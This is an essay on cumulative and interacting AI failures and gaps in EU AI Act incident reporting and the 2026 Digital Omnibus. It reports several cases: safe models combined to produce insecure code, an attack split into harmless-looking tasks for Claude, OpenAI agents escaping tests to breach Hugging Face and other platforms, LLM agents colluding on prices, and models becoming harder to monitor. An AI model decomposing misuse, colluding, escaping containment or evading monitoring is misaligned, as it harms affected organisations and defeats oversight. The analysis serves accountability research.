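In November 2026 a run of technology failures looked to many people like a cascade. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collect the explanations that the organisations gave:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace software | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun to install in the summer |
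| 13 November | US air traffic, with a nationwide halt of more than four hours | A malfunction in the aviation authority's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's music and app services | An internal update |
| 17 November | An internal network at the US National Security Agency | Problems during maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patches |

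The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI or agents. The world has enough large computer networks that several will sometimes fail close together by chance, so a cluster of failures within a week is not in itself a sign that they interacted.

AI did play an indirect part in at least one of them. AI tools had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install patches. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems then did not restart as expected, including at the National Security Agency. The tools had correctly found flaws, and the staff had good reason to fix them quickly, yet a network still went down. This is close to what the critics have in mind, but people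 installed the patches and could have tested them on spare equipment first.

### Combinations of models in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can first test each system alone, which an investigator can rarely do after an accident. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, did this with pairs of language models. Each pair combined a highly capable model that refused harmful requests with a less capable model that was more compliant. The researchers examined whether somebody with bad intentions could get more out of the two together, and in one test the task was to produce code with a deliberate security weakness.

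Across 300 test cases, the pair with the largest gain succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Other pairs gained less. For example, one weaker model succeeded in about 24% of cases alone and about 50% with help from the same strong model. One AI model graded the answers and another wrote the test questions, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to attribute to grading errors.

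The strong model never produced anything harmful, so a check of its answers would have found no problem. This is good evidence that safety tests on separate models can miss a danger in their combination. It is only weak evidence about accidents, because a person chose the models, split up the work and wanted the harmful result. That person is answerable. The same is true of a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and that Fernández Ashman and colleagues list among cumulative incidents. Many small steps added up, but the attackers had planned the whole attack and split it into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude model.

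A review of safety tests, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), claims more broadly that collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is true of the petrol stations and the pairs of models, but it is too broad as a general rule, since testing one traffic controller with a blocked exit road would predict the jam between the two cities.

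### Simulated markets and shared resources

Simulations are closer to accidental interaction because nobody in them intends the harm. A second 2026 paper with the main title *Institutional AI* studies language models that collude in a simulated Cournot market, where companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two companies have no costs and the price in euros is 120 minus their total output. If each company chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other produces, both settle on 40 units. The price is then €40, and each earns €1,600. If both hold back to 30 units, the price rises 50% to €60 and each earns €1,800. But each then has an incentive to produce more, because raising its output to 45 while its rival stayed at 30 would earn it €2,025. If programs set the companies' output, keeping the price high requires each program to respond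 to what the other does, for instance by producing more after the other has done so, and a test with only one program in the market could not reveal this.

Two agents that settle on 30 units have not malfunctioned, since each earns more than before. The paper also discusses how hard it is to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. In the substation example, the charging firms would avoid the overload if each learned to hold back in much the same way, and everybody would welcome that. A regulator that banned programs from adapting to one another would lose this benefit too.

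Other simulations concern resources that several agents share. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention experiments in which language models used up a fishery, a pasture and a supply of clean water. In a simple invented example, a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If five agents take 10 tonnes each, 50 tonnes remain and the lake is full again the next month. If they each take 12 tonnes, only two more than their sustainable share, 40 tonnes remain and grow back to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 tonnes remain and grow to 40. That is less than the usual catch of 60, so the agents empty the lake in the third month.

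People overfish too, so the mechanism is not specific to AI. Simulations can estimate how often it occurs among AI agents, but the estimate depends heavily on the set-up. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) reports 87,480 simulations of agents that shared resources or worked on joint tasks. In some simulations, up to 10% of the agents were designed to be hostile, and the rest pursued rewards that did not necessarily match the common good. A system that detected harmful behaviour and adjusted the agents' incentives reduced compromised interactions in 96% of the settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. This suggests that such behaviour is hard to remove once it exists. The simulations can't show how common it would be in a real power grid, because the operator would not knowingly connect hostile agents.

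### Rejected everywhere

AI systems can cause cumulative harm without interacting, as when hiring tools at different companies share a flaw. Hammond and colleagues list this under network effects, as "homogeneity and correlated failures".

Suppose that five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the five programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If all five employers use the same program and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. If the five employers share two independent programs, it is 1 in 100. The error rate at each employer is 10% in every case, so no employer could notice the difference by auditing its own decisions.

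Real tools fall somewhere between these extremes. Jones and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bommasani and others suggesting that models' failures are correlated, and that this matters more when companies deploy the models side by side. Tools from different vendors may run on the same general-purpose model or be trained on similar data, so five vendors do not guarantee five independent judgements. The same reasoning applies to banks that use similar models to assess borrowers.

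However, evidence about models does not yet show what happens to people. To show that software shuts qualified applicants out of a whole labour market, a researcher would have to follow the same applicants across many employers and establish which rejections were mistakes. The researcher would also have to compare the software with human recruiters, who share prejudices of their own. In lending, it is not a harm if several lenders reject an applicant who cannot afford the loan.

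This case also supports the structural argument less well than the petrol stations do. If a popular hiring tool wrongly rejects people who took time off to care for a relative, a competent tester could find that flaw by examining the one product. Hiring tools are on the Act's high-risk list, so the provider has a duty to look for such flaws. But the provider would not learn from such a test that the rejected applicants have nowhere else to apply.

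### The case for doubt

A sceptic can accept that interactions are dangerous in principle and still question whether they have caused any AI accidents. AI made no known contribution to the collapse of the Iberian grid, and the outages of November 2026 had separate and ordinary causes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face earlier that year, a single company ran them, so it was obvious whom to question.

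One explanation for the lack of cases, from Hammond and colleagues, is that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025 and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. The absence of cases when such systems were few is weak evidence of what will happen when there are many, and companies have deployed far more agents since then. But if agents become common in energy and transport and several years pass without a serious case, the sceptic's position will become much stronger.

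Doubts about simulations are better founded, because the researcher decides how many agents take part, what they are rewarded for and whether anyone can step in, and each choice can create or remove the harm. In Hirth's study of electric cars, for example, the new peak almost disappeared once the simulated electricity prices could respond to the cars. Hammond and colleagues themselves call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

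A sceptic can still object that closer inspection often turns up a single fault. The selling program in the Flash Crash took no account of price, and the Iberian grid had gaps in its voltage control. This is partly hindsight. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find something that somebody should have done better, and the blackout panel found at least 15 such failings. The fair question is whether a competent tester who examined one system beforehand would have refused to approve it. A tester might have rejected the selling program, but almost certainly not the pricing software at a German petrol station, because there was no harm to find until the station across the road installed it too.

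## Whether a joint failure can be traced and reported

When no test of a single system would have revealed a danger, accountability depends on someone noticing the harm, telling an authority, and working out which systems contributed and how. The AI Act's main provision for this is Article 73, on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. It formally began to apply in August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities have probably received few or no reports under it. A similar duty for the most advanced general-purpose models began a year earlier, and several incidents in 2026 have tested it.

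### From incident to report

A serious incident triggers the duty to report, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains how grave the harm must be. An injury that puts someone in hospital counts as serious harm to health. Damage to property must exceed 5% of the purchase price, among other criteria. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment tool excludes candidates by ethnicity. A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, as when it disables a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ends the next day would not count unless it also caused another listed harm, such as a death.

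The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider that has not finished investigating can send an incomplete report first.

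A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying log files. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission of every serious incident.

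All these duties concern the reporting provider's own system. If another company's system contributed to the harm, that company may not know about the incident and can keep updating its software and deleting old logs. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The Act sets no such period for other systems, which probably include the charging schedulers.

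### One system and one event

The European Commission published the draft guidance in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version appears to have come out since. The draft is unfinished, as several of its lists end in an ellipsis and the Commission promises to explain later how the duty fits with other reporting laws.

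Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft assumes a one-to-one link between a system and an incident. The Commission's test for causation partly answers this objection. An incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in its concrete form without it. Several things can each be necessary for the same harm, so more than one system can meet the test. The Commission also accepts indirect causes, such as an AI system's wrong analysis of a scan that a doctor relies on, or a wrong credit score that leads a lender to refuse a loan. The intermediary in all its examples is a person or an organisation rather than a second AI system, but the test does not require this. If a faulty traffic forecast caused another company's controller to block a junction, the forecast would also be an indirect cause.

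The critics have a better case on the wording. The Act refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system". The Commission quotes a broader definition in a footnote, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission aims to align with the OECD where possible, but it does not explain whether the Act should be read as broadly. Part of the Act's definition of a widespread infringement is limited to a single actor. It covers a practice that occurs at the same time in at least three countries only if the same operator is responsible in all of them, and guidance cannot change that requirement.

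The words "incident or malfunctioning" are a bigger obstacle. The Commission interprets a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The three car-charging schedulers bought electricity at the lowest price, as their makers promised. None of them malfunctioned or had an incident in this sense, so a lawyer would never reach the question of causation.

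Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise that a system's unexpected behaviour can come from interaction with other AI systems. This would help where interaction changes what a system does, as when two traffic controllers adapt to each other. It would not help with the schedulers, because each behaved as expected and only the total was unexpected.

Two of the critics' examples, software that sets fuel prices and software that trades futures, would remain outside Article 73 however the Commission worded the guidance. Neither is on the Act's high-risk list, and the Act's list of serious harms does not include overpaying. The critics also expected the guidance to become legally binding in August 2026, but only the article is binding.

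The draft offers no structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report an incident. The Act lets people complain to an authority only if they have grounds to think that somebody has infringed it, so a researcher who notices that several compliant products are causing harm together has no infringement to complain about.

### Where the reports go

Several EU laws require incident reports. Companies send them to different authorities, and one event can fall under more than one law.

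| What the report concerns | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk AI system | Provider | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| A high-risk AI system that the AI Office supervises | Provider | AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
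| Disruption of an essential service (Critical Entities Resilience Directive) | Operator | National authority for that directive | 24 hours |
| A significant incident affecting networks or information systems (NIS2) | Operator | National cybersecurity team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72 |
| A severe security incident or an exploited flaw in a digital product (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | National cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72 |
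| A major technology incident in finance (DORA) | Financial firm | Financial supervisor | Set by separate rules |

The split in reporting duties between the AI Act and other EU laws matters most for infrastructure. Under Article 73(9), providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws only have to report breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this exemption to every infrastructure system in Annex III, because the sectors concerned fall under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Providers would still have to report cases such as a program that systematically chooses poor neighbourhoods for power cuts during a shortage.

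This reading seems too broad. The operator of a water network has duties under those directives, but the company that sold it a pump controller may have none. Suppose that in the case of the two cities, the patient in the blocked ambulance dies. According to the draft, neither firm that supplied a traffic controller would have to report the death under the AI Act. The road authorities might not report it either, since a short traffic jam is probably not a significant disruption of an essential service. The draft also seems inconsistent, because elsewhere the Commission explains when an infrastructure incident reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act. The gap comes from the Commission's draft, and the Commission could close it by rewriting two paragraphs.

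The Act itself provides a similar exemption for medical devices. If the four AI products in Schnurr's hospital combined to injure a patient, their vendors would report the injury under medical device law and would use the AI Act's channel only for breaches of fundamental rights.

The Digital Omnibus splits reporting further. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report to the Office instead of a national authority. The Office then informs the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. Suppose two hiring tools together shut a group of applicants out of jobs in Germany. One provider might report to a German authority, while the other, based in Ireland, reports to the AI Office, which then informs the Irish authority.

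Both reports would still reach the Commission, because national authorities must forward theirs and the AI Office is part of the Commission. One stated aim of Article 73 is to help authorities spot harmful patterns early. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to compare reports from different companies, and each provider describes its own system.

For cybersecurity, the EU has a more unified reporting channel. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have used one online platform to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents in digital products. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a single notification normally reaches ENISA and the national teams of every member state where the product is available. This makes it easier to see when the same flaw is causing trouble in several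 countries. The platform would not have helped with the charging schedulers, which had no security flaw.

### Reports on general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal.

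The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so the Commission relies on the voluntary Code of Practice and its own guidelines to explain what the term means for a model. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the Code gives providers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. There is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that causes no concrete harm.

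### Models that left their tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI models left companies' test environments and reached other organisations' systems. These are mainly single-provider cases, because one company ran the models and held most of the records. They therefore cover only part of the problem, which is whether companies report an incident when it is fairly clear who is responsible.

The best-known case is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

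In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of code for the programming language Ruby. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required a report. Euractiv is more cautious, because the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

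OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. TNW notes that no one has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report, and OpenAI's record in these three cases supports that conclusion.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be and how the rules apply to unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes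 from a test meant to be contained.

The Commission told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. TNW writes that these duties attach once a model is on the market. Both statements can be true of a model that the company later sells, because its duties can then cover the earlier stages too. Neither settles whether the duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. In the Hugging Face case, only one of the two models was unreleased, which makes it easier to argue that the Act applied. If all the models in a future incident were internal, the company would have a much stronger argument that it did not have to report it.

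A report also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company learns what went wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that EU law does not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The investigations after the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. Uuk notes that when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This could make it harder for a company to reconstruct what even its own agents did.

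An incident involving several companies would be even harder to trace and report. Suppose agents from three developers each took one step in an attack on the same platform. Each developer could search its own records, find one harmless-looking action and reasonably conclude that it had no serious incident to report. The platform would have evidence of the whole attack but might not know whose agents were involved.

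### Which agent was responsible?

Even with a complete record, it can be hard to work out which agent caused a failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Human experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to identify both from the logs. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The human experts were often uncertain too.

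Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably score better now. But the test assumes one responsible agent and one decisive mistake, a problem that better models won't fix. This assumption is reasonable when agents cooperate on a task for a single user. In the charging case, the question of which agent made the decisive mistake has no correct answer.

Alqithami reports a much better result in simulations, where the system studied ranked the culprit first 97% of the time when 10% of the agents were hostile. The two results are not comparable, because Alqithami's simulated agents acted in simpler worlds and the researcher had planted the culprits and so knew they existed. All the agents' actions also went into a shared, tamper-evident record, which real companies' systems rarely have.

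Alqithami's method is still useful because it can divide responsibility among several agents. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For the substation, the calculation covers every order in which the charging firms could switch on one at a time. A firm's share is the proportion of those orders in which its cars push the load over the limit. With three equal firms, the last to switch on always causes the overload, and each firm is last in a third of the orders, so each bears one third of the responsibility.

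The Shapley value also assigns responsibility when there is a fourth firm. With four equal firms, all of them would be cleared under the Commission's causal test, because the substation would still have tripped if any one of them had stayed off. In the Shapley calculation, the third firm to switch on always causes the overload. Each firm is third in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each bears a quarter of the responsibility.

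The shares also reflect the firms' sizes. Suppose three firms control 2 MW, 0.8 MW and 0.8 MW, and the substation has 2.5 MW to spare. The large firm and either small one can together cause an overload, but the two small ones can't. The large firm causes the overload in four of the six orders and each small firm in one, so the large firm's share is two thirds and each small firm's is one sixth.

This calculation requires every firm's records, because it depends on what would have happened with each combination of firms. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 agents have more than a million. Alqithami estimates the shares from a sample of combinations and uses statistical patterns to infer which agents influenced one another. These patterns can mislead when agents respond to the same signal. If one firm's cars always reacted to a price change a second before another's, the first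 firm might appear to influence the second. The shares also cannot establish whether a firm deserves blame, because they don't account for what a careful firm would have done.

### Untraceable, unrecorded or unshared

Sometimes the evidence needed to trace a joint failure exists but nobody has collected it, and critics describe the failure as untraceable. According to Jankov and Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), a business that connects an outside AI service to its own software often logs what goes in and what comes out, but not the model version, the exact prompt, the documents that the service retrieved, or the settings and thresholds that shaped the result. The supplier may have replaced the model by the time somebody complains. These records are technically easy to keep. Alqithami estimates that a record of a million steps in a network of agents would take up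 less than 500 megabytes.

Other records exist, but different companies hold them. Jankov and Piernot note that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The same is true of the charging outage, since no company involved has to show its records to the others. A court can order a defendant to disclose its records, but only after someone has identified whom to sue.

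Investigators can trace a great deal when they have the records. The panel on the Iberian blackout reconstructed the whole cascade, though its final report took almost 11 months. The researchers who studied the Flash Crash and German fuel prices also had common records of what all the parties had done.

Even complete records leave some parts of a joint failure untraceable. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so running it again may not reproduce the decision that caused the harm, and a full log of its actions may not show why it took them. Experts may also disagree about how much each participant contributed, as they did over Navinder Sarao's role in the Flash Crash.

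## What the 2026 delay changed and what it left alone

Most of the AI Act's duties that bear on connected systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Digital Omnibus postponed rules that the Act's defenders rely on, covering risk management, resilience, supply chains and monitoring by deployers. Two other provisions they cite, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 82 on compliant systems that present a risk, formally began to apply in August 2026. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

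### The new dates and the reasons for them

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and legislators had to hurry because the first high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

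The high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later. Legislators made both dates fixed. The Commission had proposed them as the latest possible dates, which it could bring forward once it thought companies had enough support.

According to the recitals, the European Union delayed the date because standards, guidance, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were behind schedule, and because legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

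Neither reason concerns harm between systems. Recital 37 lists risks that the Act addresses, including bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. It calls them "inherent to AI systems", and an assessor could look for each in a single system. The list is illustrative, but it suggests that legislators reopened the Act without questioning the bounded-system assumption.

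### Late standards and late authorities

Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical steps. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the first one for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, was listed in October 2026. That standard covers quality management, meaning a provider's own procedures.

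The remaining standards may still come too late. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the main trade association for Europe's digital industry, says companies typically need at least 12 months to adopt a standard after its listing. By that measure, the standards for Annex III systems would need to be listed by 2 December 2026. In February the association expected several of them in late 2026 or 2027, so a request for another delay would not be surprising.

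The content of the standards will matter for connected systems. For instance, a risk management standard could settle whether the maker of a traffic controller must test it with a blocked exit road. Outsiders have trouble following such choices, and on 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

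In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, puts more weight on the missing national authorities. Caroli points out that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, whereas the Act requires national enforcers. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline to name them. The head of the assessors' association told Kroet that without these authorities, nobody can approve the outside assessors. A shortage of assessors matters less for critical infrastructure, because providers there assess their own systems.

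### When optimisation software counts as a safety component

The Omnibus added two paragraphs to Article 6 under which software used only for optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In critical infrastructure, AI systems count as high-risk only if they are safety components, so it matters whether the exclusion applies there too.

The exclusion also applies to infrastructure, although Recital 7 explains the change mostly in terms of regulated products. It applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", and Annex III uses the same term for roads, water and energy. An optimisation system in a grid can therefore be high-risk only if its failure would put people in danger, and in that case its provider can't avoid the classification by calling it an efficiency tool.

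The new wording seems to narrow the class slightly. The Act's general definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but the rule that brings optimisation tools back into the class covers only danger to health and safety. Software that adjusts voltage to save energy, and whose malfunction would damage fridges but not hurt anyone, may now fall outside the class.

For independent interacting systems, the main difficulty predates the Omnibus. In 2026, legislators rewrote the provisions around the high-risk test but kept the test, which depends on what would happen if one system failed. In the charging example, the substation has 2.5 MW to spare. If one firm controlled all 3.6 MW of charging, a malfunction that started every car at once would trip the substation, and the firm's software could be high-risk if it met the other conditions. If three firms each controlled 1.2 MW instead,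 no single malfunction could cause an overload, so all three programs would fall outside the high-risk class even though the neighbourhood would be no safer.

### Supply chains and machinery

The Omnibus helps companies that build on other companies' AI systems. If someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider, the original provider must now hand over adequate documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use. Companies that breach this duty, or the duty to make written agreements with their suppliers, now risk a fine.

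This would help the hospital with four connected AI products only if the hospital counted as a new provider, which is still unclear. If the hospital doesn't count as one, the new list of things to share does not apply between the risk-score vendor and the ward-alarm vendor.

For machinery, the change could weaken the links between companies. The Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, resilience, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but the Commission does not have to carry over Articles 25 and 26, which cover supply chains and deployers. In a warehouse with robots from three makers, each maker should still have to consider how its robots interact with the others, but the Act's duties on the warehouse company would no longer apply. The company would keep its duties under workplace safety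 law.

### The AI Office's new powers

The original Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems built on their provider's own model. The Omnibus extended this to systems built on a model from the same corporate group and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It also set out the Office's powers in more detail. The Office therefore supervises some independent systems that interact with each other. For example, one AI company's shopping agent and a rival's selling agent, each built on its maker's own model, might keep misleading each other, leaving customers to pay for goods that don't exist. The Office could demand records from both companies.

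The Office could also order companies to explain their systems and keep any data it considers necessary. Deleted logs are one of the obstacles to tracing a joint failure, and such an order could stop a company from deleting old logs before anyone knows its system was involved. The Office can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a binding request for information.

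These powers are weakest where cascading harm is most worrying. National authorities still supervise AI systems in critical infrastructure, even if one company made both the model and the system. They also supervise an agent that a start-up builds on another company's model, so a dispute between that agent and a large company's agent would involve two supervisors. A national authority can ask the Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, but the Office may take four months to say whether it will.

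The Office can ask questions on its own initiative, but to open a formal investigation it needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a particular company has broken the Act. It may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. If its files showed that two shops' pricing agents were keeping prices high, it apparently couldn't pass those files to a competition authority as evidence. The Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure, which does not guarantee any particular number of staff.

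### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system from the Act if it was on the market before the duties start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act had the same exemption with an earlier cut-off date, so the delay has enlarged the group of exempt systems. Recital 39 extends the exemption to every unit of the same type and model. A company that lawfully sells one pump controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without a conformity assessment.

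Soares (2026) collected warnings about this in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to sell the riskiest systems before the cut-off, because those systems have the most obligations. Caroli gave the example of a hiring tool that could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

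How long the exemption lasts in practice depends on how soon the software is redesigned. A hiring tool that its vendor keeps redesigning may lose the exemption within months, but a controller in a pumping station can run unchanged for decades. The one firm limit is that providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028, but some older systems in private use may never have to comply.

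A system stays exempt as long as its own design is unchanged. Suppose a private water company installs an exempt pump controller in 2027. Over the next five years, the company adds demand forecasts, a leak detector and a program that buys electricity when it is cheap, all from different vendors. The controller now responds to signals that didn't exist when its maker tested it, but it is still exempt. Its maker has no duty under the Act to monitor these interactions or report an incident. The exemption appears to cover everything in the Act except the outright bans, so an authority couldn't use Article 82 against the controller either.

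### The dispute over timing

DIGITALEUROPE supported a delay but objected to putting it in the same law as other amendments. It wanted legislators to postpone the deadlines quickly and then take their time over the other amendments. Otherwise, it warned, legislators would rush those amendments to secure the delay, which would lock in design flaws for years.

The association used "design flaws" mostly to mean unnecessary duties. It asked legislators to move the AI requirements for all regulated products into sector laws and to abolish the registers of high-risk systems. It also wanted the law to recognise that deployers may refuse to share the logs that providers use for monitoring. Finally, it proposed deleting Article 82, because national authorities could interpret its broad wording differently. The concern about uneven enforcement is reasonable, but deleting Article 82 would widen the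 accountability gap considerably, because it is the only one of these provisions that lets an authority act when every system involved complies. The legislators left the article unchanged. The association also requested a single entry point for reports under the AI Act and other digital laws, which could help with joint failures by making it easier to notice that several reports describe the same event.

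EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, takes the opposite view of the delay. Its *AI Omnibus deal* calls the Omnibus a rollback and says that "Delaying safeguards is not a neutral administrative step". It argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, money and enforcement instead of reopening a law that had barely begun to apply. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* is largely the same text, because both come from a joint analysis by nine organisations, including Amnesty International. The groups object that providers who exempt their own systems from the high-risk class now have to publish less about them. They also fear that companies will describe AI in machinery as optimisation or quality control, which would make its effects on workers harder to address. According to Uuk, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

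EDRi comes close to the structural argument when it says that AI harms do not fit neatly into "product safety boxes". But its remedy is to apply the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024. That would have protected people from faulty high-risk systems 16 months earlier, a substantial benefit, but it would have done nothing about the charging schedulers.

Vera Lúcia Raposo also blames the Act's design, but for nearly the opposite reason. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Her examples include standards that must serve sectors as different as health care and policing, a shortage of bodies qualified to assess products under several laws at once, and a computing threshold for general-purpose models that few developers can apply with confidence. More time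 could solve some of these problems, since standards bodies can finish standards and governments can approve more assessors, but it is less likely to resolve her objection to standards that have to fit every sector.

Raposo praises one part of the Omnibus, a new ban on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent. She thinks this shows that the EU can still fix a specific problem when it chooses to. Legislators added the ban while passing the law under pressure, so lack of time does not fully explain why they added nothing on interactions between AI systems.

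Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, writes in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the ALFIE research project, that the Omnibus reflects a change in political priorities. He says the original Act concentrated on risk and rights, while the Omnibus does more to remove what businesses see as barriers to innovation. He also notes that passing a law only starts a process that can take years. On this reading, the debate was about how heavy the existing duties should be, which may be why duties between systems received so little attention.

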